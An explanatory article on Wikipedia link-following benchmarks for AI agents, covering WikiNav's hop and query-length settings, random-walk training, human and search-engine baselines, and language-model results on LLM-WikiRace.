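A link-following task gets harder if the target is further away or the agent knows less about it. WikiNav has a setting for each, the hop limit N_h and the number of sentences in the query, N_q. Nogueira and Cho name each version after its settings, so WikiNav-16-4 allows 16 hops and gives the agent four sentences. They tested nine versions, with N_h at 4, 8 or 16 and N_q at 1, 2 or 4, and concluded that the two settings control the difficulty well. Success rates move in the expected direction, but N_h is not the distance to the target, and the number of sentences is only a rough guide to how much the agent learns from the query.

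### Hops allowed, steps walked and shortest path

WebNav's random walks have N_h/2 steps, so a WikiNav-16 target comes from an eight-step walk. The shortest path to the target may be less than eight steps because walks can double back.

| | WikiNav-4 | WikiNav-8 | WikiNav-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hops allowed (N_h) | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Steps in the random walk | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Possible shortest path lengths | 2 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 8 |

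Only WikiNav-4 has a fixed distance between start and target. Its walks take two steps, so no target is more than two hops from the start, and the rules exclude targets fewer than two hops away.

A walk can end much closer to its start than its number of steps suggests. On the eight-page site, 21 out of every 36 four-step walks from Main topics end there or one hop away, which is too close to count as targets. Ten end two hops away, four end three hops away, and only one ends four hops away, at House arrest. Two thirds of the usable targets are only two hops from the start. A site this small exaggerates the effect, because a walker has few places to go except back.

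The *Jeopardy!* paths average 5.8 hops, with a standard deviation of 1.2. If their targets are typical of Wikipedia articles, many targets of eight-step walks in WikiNav itself are probably five or six hops away.

Nogueira and Cho call the half-length walk an artificial limit, which they chose to save computation. It gives the agent at least twice as many hops as it needs. An early version of their paper shows a successful WikiNav-4 trial whose query was a sentence about smoking rates among young adults. The agent used all four hops, going through categories for health, education by country and smoking by country to a list of countries by cigarette consumption. The target must have been two hops from the start, so the agent either took a detour or found another page that contains the same sentence, which also counts.

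Even researchers in the field confuse walk length with the number of hops allowed. Zaheer and colleagues compare their agent's 90.2% success on 20-step tasks with 12.5% on WikiNav's "16 step tasks", but 20 is the length of their random walk and 16 is the number of hops WikiNav allows. WikiNav's walks had eight steps, so the closest match is their ten-step task, where the agent reached 92.8%. The correction hardly matters here because the gap is so wide, but it could reverse a closer comparison. Their agents also had 100 steps on every task, which is 20 times the walk length on the shortest tasks and five times on the longest.

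### How fast the choices multiply

A page in WikiNav has 4.29 links on average. If every page had exactly that many, the number of routes would grow like this:

- two hops: 4.29² ≈ 18 routes
- four hops: 4.29⁴ ≈ 340 routes
- eight hops: 4.29⁸ ≈ 115,000 routes

The agent may take twice as many hops as the walk did, and 16 hops would give about 13 billion routes. Nogueira and Cho consider it almost obvious that a larger N_h makes the task harder, since the search space grows exponentially.

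These figures are far too low to account for the size of the datasets. WikiNav-4 has 8,000 examples across its training, validation and test sets, and all their targets should be two hops from the start. Even if WebNav had used all five candidate queries from every page, it would have needed 1,600 target pages, but the average predicts only 18. The same calculation for WikiNav-8 gives about 208,000 pages, compared with 340 routes.

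The average number of links per page is misleading because a few hubs have most of the links. The standard deviation is 13.85, more than three times the average. Suppose a site has 100 pages, where one hub links to the other 99 and each of those links only to the hub. There are 99 two-hop routes from any page, because each route uses exactly one of the hub's 99 links, but squaring the average of 1.98 links per page gives an estimate of only about four.

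Agents reach hubs much more often than they would by drawing pages at random, because many links lead to hubs. If we roughly assume that the chance of landing on a page is proportional to its number of links, the average page an agent lands on has (13.85² + 4.29²) / 4.29 ≈ 49 links. Two hops then give about 2,400 routes, which fits the size of WikiNav-4 much better. Wikispeedia players also usually reached a hub with their first click.

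However, a site can have many more routes than pages. The hub site has 9,801 four-hop routes but only 100 pages. Longer walks on Wikipedia also run out of new pages to reach, since the average distance between pages in LAW's graph is only 4.94 hops. Beyond five or six hops, a longer walk adds many more routes but doesn't take the target much further away. Raising N_h from 8 to 16 may therefore lengthen the typical shortest path by only a hop or two.

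### What goes into the query

WebNav chooses a query with a standard score called TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. In a common version, the score of a word on a page is

tf × log(N / n)

where tf is the number of times the word appears on the page, N is the number of pages on the site, and n is the number of pages that contain the word. With logarithms to base 2, "1543" on the Copernicus page scores 1 × log(8/1) = 3, because no other page of the small site has it. "Theory" also appears on the Galileo page and scores 1 × log(8/2) = 2. A word found on all eight pages would score 0 however often it appeared.

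WebNav averages these scores over the words of each candidate passage and draws the query from the five highest-scoring passages, to avoid trivial queries such as "He died there." But a word that identifies a page does not always help an agent find it. In the Copernicus query, "1543" has one of the highest scores, and it is the clue that points to History, the wrong choice at the first hop.

More sentences give the agent more chances to correct a misleading word. In one failed WikiNav-4-1 trial, the one-sentence query listed types of exercise, including the Tactical Exercise Without Troops, which uses a map or a model of the ground. Nogueira and Cho's agent went to sports, then physical exercise, then bodyweight exercise, and ended at a page on range of motion in exercise machines. A second sentence that mentioned an army might have corrected the mistake. People need the extra text too. In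 Nogueira and Cho's trials with volunteers, queries of fewer than four sentences led to too few successes for useful statistics, so their main human test used only four-sentence queries.

### Do the two settings control the difficulty?

The best 2016 agent, a neural network that keeps a memory of its route, had these success rates:

| Query | N_h = 4 | N_h = 8 | N_h = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 22.9% | 15.8% | 12.5% |
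| Two sentences | 41.7% | 24.5% | 17.8% |
| Four sentences | 46.8% | 34.2% | 28.2% |

The success rate falls with each added hop at every query length, and rises with query length at every hop setting. The same holds for the three weaker agents that Nogueira and Cho trained, so the pattern isn't specific to one agent design. At each hop setting, the success rate is roughly twice as high with four-sentence queries as with one-sentence queries.

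With four-sentence queries, lengthening the random walk from two steps to four cut success from 46.8% to 34.2%, or to 73% of its former level. If each further step carried the same risk, success would fall to about 18% at eight steps, but the agent reached 28.2%. So the task gets harder more slowly than the number of steps suggests, and much more slowly than the number of possible routes grows.

#### Unequal training

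One likely reason is that the agent for WikiNav-16 had 12 million training examples, 2,000 times as many as the 6,000 for WikiNav-4. The extra training probably hid some of the difficulty of longer routes, and WikiNav-4 might look much easier if its agent had trained on as many examples. Training each agent on the same number of examples would separate the effects of route length and training, which the published grid can't do.

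The kind of route an agent trains on matters, as well as the number of routes. On their graph of 200,000 nodes, Zaheer and colleagues trained one agent on random walks and another on the shortest paths between start and target. They tested both on targets sampled by random walk.

| Training routes | 5-step targets | 10-step targets | 20-step targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 85.3% | 76.4% | 67.5% |
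| Shortest paths | 86.7% | 85.0% | 84.6% |

The second agent hardly did worse as the walks got longer. The first agent's decline therefore came largely from learning to copy long, wandering routes, and little from the distance itself. WikiNav's agents also learned from random walks, so some of the decline across its grid may have the same cause. Zaheer and colleagues used random walks on the full Wikipedia because computing all the shortest paths there would take too long.

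#### Easy hops and hard ones

Some hops take much less judgment than others. Nogueira and Cho show a seven-hop route to the page for the 1918 Kentucky Derby, a horse race. It goes through categories for sports, sports events, sports events by city, sports events in Louisville, the Kentucky Derby, and Kentucky Derby races. Once an agent has worked out that the query is about a horse race in Kentucky, most of the remaining hops only require choosing a narrower category. A three-hop route that has to switch subjects could be harder. Every WikiNav trial starts at the top of this category system, so a higher N_h may add many easy hops.

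N_h also sets both the walk length and the hop limit. WikiNav-16 has more distant targets than WikiNav-4 but also allows more mistakes on the way, so the grid can't show the effect of either change alone.

#### What counts as a sentence

One of Nogueira and Cho's reviewers found it strange to measure a query's difficulty in sentences, which vary widely in length, and asked for a measure based on words. The published examples support this objection. Four one-sentence queries have between 15 and 22 words, while the Kentucky Derby query has several sentences or fragments but only about 26 words. WebNav also splits text imperfectly. One query begins with "Predictability", apparently a section heading attached to the first sentence, and the Derby query seems to include "Full Results" as a separate passage. Some of the gain from two sentences to four may therefore come from only a few extra words.

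#### More than one right answer

Nogueira and Cho note that shorter queries lead to several correct answers, because any page that contains the query counts as a target. A sentence about a race's prize money could appear on the pages for several years of that race, but a four-sentence passage will rarely appear on more than one page. A lower N_q therefore makes the task harder by giving the agent less information, but it may also make the task easier by adding targets. The grid shows that the loss of information has the larger effect overall, but without a count of targets per query, we can't tell how much harder one-sentence queries would be if each had a single target.

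During training, the agent learns to reach only the page where the walk ended. It gets no credit for reaching a different page with the same sentence, though that page would earn a reward of 1 in the test.

### One sentence against the full text

Zaheer and colleagues tested the effect of a short query more directly. In their navigation task, the agent gets the full text of the target node, a block of about 100 words. In their sentence search task, it gets one sentence chosen at random from that text. They don't use a TF-IDF filter, so some sentences are probably vague. The graph, the step budget and the way of picking targets stay the same.

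| Graph | Agent gets | 5-step walk | 10-step walk | 20-step walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 nodes | Full text | 85.3% | 76.4% | 67.5% |
| 200,000 nodes | One sentence | 60.7% | 47.6% | 34.6% |
| 38.5 million nodes | Full text | 96.1% | 94.1% | 89.8% |
| 38.5 million nodes | One sentence | 96.3% | 92.8% | 90.2% |

On the small graph, the short query lowers the score by 25 to 33 points, and the drop grows with the length of the walk. This matches WikiNav's grid. On the full graph, the drop disappears.

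Zaheer and colleagues attribute the better results on the full graph mainly to far more training data. Familiarity may also have helped, since only about 10% of the nodes in the full test graph were new to its agent, while the small test graph was all new to its agent. If an agent has often seen a paragraph during training, a single sentence from it may be enough to suggest which part of the encyclopedia it belongs to. Many links changed between the 2017 and 2018 copies, but an agent can benefit from knowing the pages without remembering exact routes.

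The agent's design also changes the result. The full-graph figures in the table come from the best of four designs for sentence search. With one sentence instead of the full text, two of the others scored 17 and 12.5 points lower on the 20-step task, while the fourth scored 6 to 9 points higher on all three tasks. A difference in training helps explain the fourth design's result. In sentence search, the program also trains a separate component to read the query, whereas in this design's navigation task it relies on a fixed, general-purpose reader. How much harder a short query is therefore depends on what the agent has seen and how it learned to read.

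### Sorting trials by shortest path

LLM-WikiRace drops the random walk and sorts its games by the real distance. Ziomek and colleagues computed the shortest paths, drew start pages at random and picked targets at the distances they wanted. Each difficulty level, or split, is divided equally between two path lengths:

| Split | Shortest path length | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 or 4 hops | 200 |
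| Medium | 5 or 6 hops | 150 |
| Hard | 7 or 8 hops | 100 |

The harder splits have fewer games because models usually take more steps in them, which costs more. All three splits have a budget of 30 steps, so distance varies while the budget stays fixed, which isn't possible with WikiNav's settings.

Ziomek and colleagues chose these settings after an experiment with Llama 3 70B. They grouped games by shortest path length and measured the completion rate (the share of games the model finished) over 50 games as they raised the step budget. At any given budget, the model finished fewer games when the shortest path was longer. A larger budget helped at first because the model could recover from early mistakes, but the completion rate levelled off well before 30 steps at every path length. In the games it won, the model also took more unnecessary steps when the path was longer, perhaps because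 it had more chances to go wrong.

In the finished benchmark, the same model won 84.5% of easy games, 39.3% of medium games and 7% of hard ones. Even the best model tested had a win rate that fell from 96% on easy games to 29% on hard ones.

Here the difficulty grows faster than the hop count. Two extra hops, from easy to medium, cut Llama's success rate to a little under half of its easy-level rate. If the next two hops had cut it by the same proportion, Llama would have won about 18% of the hard games, but it won 7%. In WikiNav, the same calculation predicts 18%, and the actual rate was 28%.

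The likely reason is that distant pages are also obscure. Most connected pages in a graph like Wikipedia's are only a few hops apart, so a target seven or eight hops away probably has very few links pointing to it. The player has to find one of the few pages that link to it, and knowing the right subject may not be enough. A random walk has the opposite bias, towards well-linked pages. Shortest path length is the better measure of distance, but the hard split also tests obscurity.

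Hop count also predicts difficulty only on average, and a single game can be harder than its hop count suggests. One easy game started at Luminogram, a kind of photograph made without a camera, and its target, Ionides, was three hops away. Gemini 3 was on the Parthenon page at steps 9, 15 and 26 before it got out of the loop and won.

#### How much the budget matters

The flat curves suggest that more than 30 steps would hardly help that one model, but a program that doesn't get stuck in loops can gain a great deal from a larger budget. The ten games in the test by Ebrahimi and colleagues had an average shortest path of 12.4 hops, much longer than in LLM-WikiRace's hard split. With up to 5,000 hops per game, even a program that clicked links at random won nine of the ten. The title-matching program with a memory averaged 155 hops and the human player 45, so both would probably have lost some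 of these games under a budget of 30. Path length is therefore a poor guide to difficulty unless the budget is also known.

Hickey and colleagues do not sort their random pairs of pages by distance, so their success rate depends on how far apart the pages in the graph happen to be. Some models did better on French Wikipedia than on English. Hickey and colleagues suggest that this may be because the French graph is smaller and better connected, not because the models are better at French.

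### Why query length disappears when the target has a name

LLM-WikiRace has no equivalent of WikiNav's N_q. A WikiNav query has to identify the target and help the agent decide which links to follow, and a longer passage does both better. LLM-WikiRace gives the target's title, which identifies it completely because only one page has that title. The model relies on what it already knows to choose links. A model that knows fibrin is a protein in blood clots would learn little about where to go from three more sentences of the article.

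In LLM-WikiRace, the difficulty that N_q controlled depends instead on how well the model knows the target's title. "Fibrin" suggests medicine, but "Ionides" is a family name. Gemini 3 had to work out that the page was probably about a family of art collectors before it could look for London museums. The benchmark has no setting for how familiar a title is, and obscure titles may well be more common among its distant targets.

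Hickey and colleagues reduce this problem by giving every player a summary of the target as well as its title. They also tested a very small set of targets added to Wikipedia in 2024, after the models were trained. New articles have fewer links, so they are harder to reach regardless of what the player knows. On these targets, the success rate of a simple TF-IDF program, which compares words and has no other knowledge of the subject, fell by a larger proportion than that of any language model. The models apparently didn't need to have seen an article before if they were given its summary.

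## Agents trained to follow links, from 2016 to 2022

In 2016, Nogueira and Cho trained the first agents to attempt WikiNav, neural networks they called NeuAgents. The best one found 28.2% of the targets with 16 hops and a four-sentence query. In 2022, Zaheer and colleagues trained agents that reached more than 90% of their targets, though on a different graph and under easier rules. Both groups taught their agents to copy routes that a program had made by clicking links at random.

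### How the 2016 agent chose a link

A NeuAgent reads the current page as the average of its word vectors, φ(*s*), and the query in the same way, as φ(*q*). A separate program had already learned the word vectors from a large body of text. The agent then combines the two averages with what it remembers of the route:

*h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, φ(*s*), φ(*q*))

The state, *h*ₜ, is a list of numbers that the agent updates on each page. The function *f* is a recurrent neural network, which takes its own previous state as an input. Nogueira and Cho used a type called long short-term memory (LSTM), which learns what to keep in the state and what to drop. They also built a simpler agent that leaves out *h*ₜ₋₁ and so treats every page as if it were the first in the trial.

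The state is roughly a description of the page the agent should look for next. To score a link, the agent multiplies the state by the linked page's vector, number by number, and adds up the products. The total is high when both vectors have large values in the same places. Stopping leads to no page, so the agent learns a vector for it in training and scores it like a link. The agent then raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities that add up to 1.

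Suppose the agent is on the Astronomy page of the small site and looking for Copernicus. Its scores are 2 for Copernicus, 1 for Galileo, and 0 for both Science and stopping. Raising *e* to these scores gives about 7.4, 2.7, 1 and 1, so the agent gives Copernicus a probability of 61%, Galileo 22%, and the other two 8% each.

In training, the agent gets one recorded path for each query. Each move on the path, including the stop at the end, has a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to that move. If the recorded path went from Astronomy to Copernicus, the loss for that move would be about 0.5. If it went through Galileo, the loss would be about 1.5, and training would push the agent towards the longer route. A single random path can therefore teach the agent to take a longer route than necessary, so the agent needs to see many paths.

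Nogueira discusses another weakness of copying in the 2019 thesis. The agent practises only on pages that lie on a recorded route. After one wrong click in a test, it reaches a kind of page it has never practised on, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

Beam search partly makes up for this by keeping four routes at each hop. The probability of a route is the product of the probabilities of its moves. A route that starts with a 50% link and continues with a 40% link has a probability of 20%. One that starts with a 30% link and continues with a 90% link has a probability of 27%, so it ranks higher, although an agent that always took the most probable link would never have tried it. At first, beam search brought little benefit because the trained agents gave nearly all the probability to one link on each page. Nogueira corrected this by adding a term to the training loss that favours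 more evenly spread probabilities.

### What memory and size added

The thesis also has scores for two agents that Nogueira added after the 2016 experiments. With four-sentence queries, the full series looks like this:

| Agent | 4 hops allowed | 16 hops allowed |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, one layer of 512 units | 45.1% | 2.9% |
| Memory, one layer of 512 units | 44.8% | 3.6% |
| Memory, eight layers of 2,048 units | 39.5% | 21.9% |
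| The same, with attention to the query | 46.8% | 28.2% |
| The same, with attention to the page as well | 47.3% | 29.9% |
| The same, with reinforcement learning | 49.8% | 30.9% |

Nogueira and Cho conclude that access to the history of the route helps with long-term planning. The effect in the small networks is consistent but tiny, at 0.7 points with 16 hops. The larger network, which also had a memory, gained 18 points, but they did not train a large network without memory, so the gain might come from size alone.

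Larger networks also need more training data. On the 4-hop task, which had only about 6,000 training examples, the large network did worse than the small one at all three query lengths, probably because it overfit.

Attention replaces the plain average of the query's words with a weighted average, and the agent recalculates the weights on every page. For the query about the 1918 Kentucky Derby, it gave the most weight to "Kentucky", "Derby" and "race". An agent can therefore use one part of the query to choose a broad subject and another part later, and attention added 6.3 points on the longest task. An agent can still lose track of half of the query. In one failed trial, the query said that human mobility is surprisingly predictable although researchers model it as a random process. The agent went from creativity to applied mathematics and then mathematical finance, and stopped at "Stable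 process", which matches the part about a random process but not the part about human mobility.

One of Nogueira and Cho's reviewers objected that these programs were not agents in the usual sense, only classifiers trained on correct answers. Another asked whether reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards its own actions earn, would suit the task better. The last row of the table shows Nogueira's test of that idea. The agent first learned by copying, because an untrained agent would almost never find a target and so would have no rewards to learn from. It then navigated by itself, took a random action one time in ten, and learned to predict the reward that each move would lead to. Since it visited wrong pages too, it could learn how to recover from them. It improved by one point on the longest task and by 2.5 points on the shortest, and the 2.5 points could be chance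 with 1,000 test queries. Learning from its own mistakes evidently didn't remove most of the difficulty.

### Five volunteers

Nogueira and Cho also asked five volunteers to try up to 20 four-sentence queries each, with up to two hours to do so. Like the agents, the volunteers could follow four links from a page. They could also give up on a query. They found 14.5% of the targets with 4 hops allowed, 8.8% with 8 and 5.0% with 16. The best agent of 2016 found three to six times as many on the same tasks.

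Five volunteers with 20 queries each made at most 100 attempts, so a score of 5.0% means at most five successes. They did slightly better than the small networks on the longest task, but with so few attempts the difference means little.

Nogueira and Cho give two reasons for the poor human scores. They had trained the agents, but not the volunteers, specifically on Wikipedia, and the volunteers quickly got tired of reading article after article. They conclude that the benchmark is good for testing machines but not for comparing them with people. The thesis adds that a person might need months or years to learn how the site's pages connect, and treats the low scores as a sign that human ability isn't the upper limit on performance.

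A reviewer said more bluntly that the task is not a natural way to explore Wikipedia, so the poor human results were no surprise and the comparison shows only that people are bad at exploring it in this way. That seems right, because people can follow links well enough. Wikispeedia's players, who knew the name of their target and moved around a site about a thousand times smaller, finished 46% of their games, and many of those who gave up may have got bored. The volunteers also had to search long pages for a passage whose subject they had to guess, which is tiring for a person but takes a program almost no effort.

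### Quiz clues and search engines

*End-to-End Web Navigation* (Nogueira and Cho, 2016) presented the agent as an alternative to the search engine. A search engine gathers pages, builds an index of which pages contain each word, and uses the index to find candidates. The agent would replace all three stages with navigation. To test this, Nogueira and Cho used the *Jeopardy!* queries described earlier, which they call WikiNav-Jeopardy. Each query is a quiz clue, and the target is the article whose title is the answer.

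Of the 133,000 clues, 113,000 were for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. The clues stayed in their original order, so the training and test clues came from different episodes of the programme. Each training clue came with one path to the answer.

The measure is recall at *K*, the share of clues for which the right article is among the *K* articles that a system returns. The agent follows *K* routes at once and returns the page at the end of each. One version trained only on the clues, while another trained on WikiNav's 12 million examples of eight-step walks with four-sentence queries before training on the clues. The comparison systems were Google, restricted to Wikipedia, and Lucene, a widely used open-source search program.

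| System | 1 article | 4 articles | 40 articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuAgent, trained on WikiNav first | 18.9% | 23.6% | 38.3% |
| NeuAgent, trained on clues only | 13.9% | 20.2% | 33.2% |
| Google | 14.0% | 22.1% | 25.9% |
| Lucene | 6.3% | 14.7% | 36.3% |

Training on WikiNav helped the agent, which suggests that skill at finding sentences carries over to answering clues. Without that training, the agent only matched Google on the first article and did worse on the first four.

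The agent outperformed Lucene mainly at ranking the right article first, which it did three times as often. When each returned 40 articles, the agent's list included the right one only two percentage points more often. In the thesis, which extends the list to 100 articles, the agent's list included it 47.6% of the time and Lucene's 46.6%. To return 40 articles, the agent had to follow 40 routes at once, ten times as many as in WikiNav.

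### Is it just a search problem?

The simplest objection to WikiNav, which one reviewer raised, is that a search engine could find the target by matching words. Another reviewer pointed out that a person would put the query sentence in quotation marks and search for it.

Nogueira and Cho ran their comparison with Google and Lucene on quiz clues, so it doesn't show how well a search engine would do on WikiNav's own queries. Searching for a clue in quotation marks would not help, because the clue is not a sentence from the target article. WikiNav's queries are, so a quoted search would very probably find far more than 28.2% of the targets, unless errors in how WebNav splits sentences prevented matches.

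The choice of clues also favours the agent. A reviewer observed that *Jeopardy!* clues seem deliberately hard to use as search queries and asked for an analysis of why the agent beat the search engines on them. Clue writers avoid the obvious words, so the Copernicus clue names Galileo, and an engine that matches words returns Galileo instead. The agent was trained on 113,000 clues, while the search engines had not been adapted to the quiz.

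The thesis supports the reviewer's suspicion that much of the engines' trouble lay in how the clues were worded. Nogueira later trained a program to rewrite queries before they went to Lucene. On the same clues, rewriting raised recall at 40 from 23.4% to 33.7%. Simply adding distinctive words from the first results raised it to 29.9%.

Those experiments also cast some doubt on the baselines. In them, unaided Lucene scored 23.4% and Google 30.1%, but in the earlier comparison Lucene scored 36.3% and Google 25.9%, so even which engine does better depends on the set-up. The agent's two-point lead over Lucene is much smaller than the difference between Lucene's two scores.

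By 2019, Nogueira had narrowed the claim, acknowledging in the thesis that the agent needs densely linked documents, which Wikipedia has and the web in general does not. Building an agent that could handle every kind of page design would take an enormous engineering effort. The query-rewriting program avoided this by leaving an existing search engine to gather and index pages.

Google and Lucene had processed every article in advance, whereas during a trial the agent saw only the pages on its routes and the pages they linked to. It still put the right article first more often than either engine. WikiNav is therefore a reasonable test of whether a program can tell where a link is likely to lead, but a score on it is weak evidence about the best way to find a sentence.

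### Learning from random walks

Zaheer and colleagues give links a smaller role. In their view, search engines reliably get a person near the right page, but the answer may be a few links from the top results. Consistent with this, Nogueira's thesis reports that the top Wikipedia article contained an answer to only half of the questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real questions that people typed into Google.

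The agents learned by behavioural cloning, which means predicting what a demonstrator did, and the demonstrator was a random walk. At each step, the agent gets the current node and the node where the walk ended, and has to predict the next link in the walk. This needs no human players, rewards or search for good routes, so the supply of training examples is practically unlimited.

A random walk doesn't aim at anything, so it is strange that copying one should teach an agent to aim. The explanation is that the agent learns the target only after the walk has ended there. Let *u* be the current page, *v* a page it links to, and *g* the page where the walk ended. By Bayes' rule,

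P(*v* | *u*, *g*) ∝ P(*v* | *u*) × P(*g* | *v*)

P(*v* | *u*) is the chance of clicking the link to *v*, which is the same for every link on the page. P(*g* | *v*) is the chance that random clicking from *v* ends at *g* in the remaining steps. So among walks that ended at *g*, the most common next page is the one from which random clicking is most likely to end at *g*, which is usually a page closer to *g*.

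The eight-page site shows both the strength and the weakness of this method. Only two four-step walks from Main topics end at Copernicus. One goes through Science, Astronomy and Galileo, with a probability of 1/36, and the other goes through History, Science and Astronomy, with a probability of 1/24. At Astronomy, three fifths of the successful walks go straight to Copernicus and two fifths go through Galileo. None goes back to Science, although a third of all random clicks from Astronomy lead there, so an agent that copies the successful walks learns to avoid that link. But at Main topics, three fifths of them choose History, although going straight to Science is shorter. The walks have exactly four steps, one more than the shortest route needs, so the agent also learns to take an unnecessary step.

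This is probably why the agents that copied random walks did worse than those that copied shortest paths, especially on distant targets. On the full Wikipedia, forward walks still worked best in practice. They took almost no computation to generate, whereas shortest paths took too long to compute, and forward walks gave more varied examples than backward walks. The test targets also came from forward walks, which may have given agents trained on them an advantage.

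On the full graph of 38 million nodes, the best version of the agent reached 96% of targets from 5-step walks and 92% of targets from 20-step walks within 100 moves. These figures aren't comparable with the 29% of hard games that the best language model won in the test by Ziomek and colleagues, because those games allow only 30 steps and the models had no training on the graph.

#### Why the comparison with 2016 is loose

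Zaheer and colleagues say in a footnote that an exact comparison with NeuAgent isn't feasible. The 12.5% they cite for NeuAgent does match their own 90.2% in query length, since both come from one-sentence queries. The 96% and 92% come from agents that had the full text of the target, so the nearest 2016 result is the 28.2% for four-sentence queries, or 30.9% with the later reinforcement learning.

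The rules differ more than the queries. The 2022 agent had 100 moves and did not need to stop on the right page, so it could wander for a long time, as an agent trained on random walks might, and still succeed. The denser graph gave it more ways back after a mistake, but also more wrong links to choose from.

Some of the gap must be real progress, since Zaheer and colleagues had far more data and better programs for reading text. To find out how much, one would have to run their agent on WikiNav with its 16-hop limit and stop action.

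#### From navigation to answers

Zaheer and colleagues then used the trained agent on two practical tasks, Natural Questions and FEVER, a test in which a program checks claims against evidence in Wikipedia. They combined the agent's link choices and text vectors with a basic TF-IDF search and a program that ranks the results. The combination improved on basic search and was competitive with the strongest systems of the time.

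Links should help with fact checking. Suppose someone claims that the director of a certain film was born in Paris. A search for the words of the claim will probably find the film's article, but the birthplace is in the director's article, which the claim doesn't name but which is one link away. Using an agent to follow that link also answers the 2016 reviewers better than the contest with Google did, because word matching does this part of the job badly.

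## How large language models do when they follow links

The agents of 2016 and 2022 learned to follow links by copying recorded routes, in one case 12 million of them. Large language models get no such training and rely on a prompt and what their general training taught them about the world and Wikipedia. By mid-2026 the best models won nearly every game whose target was three or four hops away, but lost most games at seven or eight hops. It is less clear whether they play better than people, and how much they plan rather than recall Wikipedia's links.

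### Scores on LLM-WikiRace

Ziomek and colleagues tested 29 models on their easy, medium and hard games, with 30 steps per game. The table lists results for the stronger models as of June 2026, ordered by success on hard games. The last column counts steps beyond the shortest path in the medium games that each model won.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra steps, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
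| Gemini 3.1 | 96.0% | 69.8% | 29.0% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 95.0% | 66.0% | 23.0% | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.5% | 56.0% | 18.0% | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 91.0% | 54.7% | 17.0% | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.0% | 56.7% | 16.0% | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 91.0% | 56.7% | 15.2% | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 60.0% | 15.0% | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 85.5% | 46.0% | 11.0% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 50.7% | 10.0% | 3.2 |
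| Kimi K2 | 87.5% | 45.3% | 7.0% | 5.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.5% | 39.3% | 7.0% | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 90.0% | 44.7% | 5.0% | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 71.5% | 24.7% | 4.0% | 7.6 |

Ten of the 29 models, all small or mid-sized open ones, won no hard games. The table describes the first half of 2026, and developers have released stronger models since.

The order near the top is uncertain because there were only 100 hard games, so a score of 29% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Gemini 3.1 beat Gemini 3 by six games, which could be chance, and the five models from Claude Opus 4.5 down to GPT-5 are within three games of one another. Google's lead over the other companies is more believable, because its two newest models came first and second at all three levels.

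GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-5 at every level, which surprised Ziomek and colleagues. This may be because it reasoned less. It used about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per step, compared with about 1,800 for GPT-5. But using more tokens doesn't guarantee better play, since Kimi K2 used about 8,100 per step and won seven hard games.

Strong models now score about the same on easy games. *Wikipedia Speedrun Benchmark*, a small public leaderboard, listed 12 programs in August 2026, each of which had apparently played 35 games with a limit of 25 clicks. Seven language models, from GPT-5 Nano to GPT-5.2, tied at 97.1%, with one loss each. Three embedding models, which only pick the link most similar to the target, won 31 to 33 games each, so a high score on games like these is not evidence of planning.

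### Knowing which pages are linked

Some models may win more often just because they know more about which pages link to which. To measure this, Ziomek and colleagues gave models 1,000 pairs of page titles and asked whether the first page links to the second. It does in 200 of the pairs. In another 600, the second page is two, three or four hops away. In the last 200, only the second page links to the first. A model is likely to get these last pairs wrong if it knows the two subjects are related but not which page mentions the other.

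They scored the answers with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of real links to which it answers "yes". A model that always answered "yes" would have a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1, and so an F1 of 0.33.

Among instruct models, which are trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length before answering, a higher F1 went with a higher success rate in the game. Reasoning models had success rates up to 20 points higher than instruct models with a similar F1, averaged over the three levels. Ziomek and colleagues call this difference the planning gap and suggest that it comes from training in reasoning. The exception was GPT-5 Mini, which did about as well as an instruct model with the same knowledge would. They suspect that OpenAI limits the model's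 reasoning to save money, but say this is speculation.

The gap shows that something besides knowledge of links matters, but it doesn't show that this is planning, because the reasoning models also differ from the instruct models in size, age and training data, and the probe tests only one kind of knowledge. In one game, the start was Vielsalm, a town in Belgium, and the target was Sječevac, a village in Croatia. Gemini 3 went to Belgium, Croatia, Zagreb, Samobor and then Sječevac. Claude Opus 4.5 placed the village in Serbia, so it went from Belgium to Serbia and wandered from one Serbian town to another. It reached the Croatia page at step 15 but clicked back to Serbia. Both are reasoning models and both had a sensible plan, but Claude lost because it never corrected its mistake about the village's location.

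### Training a small model on the game

Ziomek and colleagues also tried to train the skill directly in Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. They used a form of reinforcement learning called DAPO on 1,000 pairs of start and target pages between two and six hops apart. The model received the game prompt at the start page and earned a reward of 1 if it chose the link with the shortest path to the target, and 0 otherwise.

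| Training steps | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.5% | 1.3% | 0% |
| 50 | 24.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| 100 | 41.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| 300 | 67.5% | 4.6% | 0% |

Training on the game tripled the success rate on easy games, but hardly improved it on medium games and did not improve it on hard ones. Some of the gain on easy games probably came from learning to follow instructions, which the base model could not yet do when training began. The instruct version of the same model wins 49% of easy games and 4% of medium ones in a slightly different version of the test. Compared with general instruction training, training on the game may therefore have added about 18 points on easy games and almost nothing on medium ones.

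Ziomek and colleagues also write that they ensured there was overlap between the training pairs and the easy or medium games. They presumably meant no overlap. If the sentence is correct as printed, the model could have memorized some of the test games.

The training method helps explain why the harder games didn't improve. Every training example was a single choice on a start page, so the model never practised recognising pages it had already visited or abandoning a plan that wasn't working. Ziomek and colleagues suggest training on whole games next. The model may also be too small to know enough, since other open models of its size won at most one hard game out of 100.

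### Going round in circles

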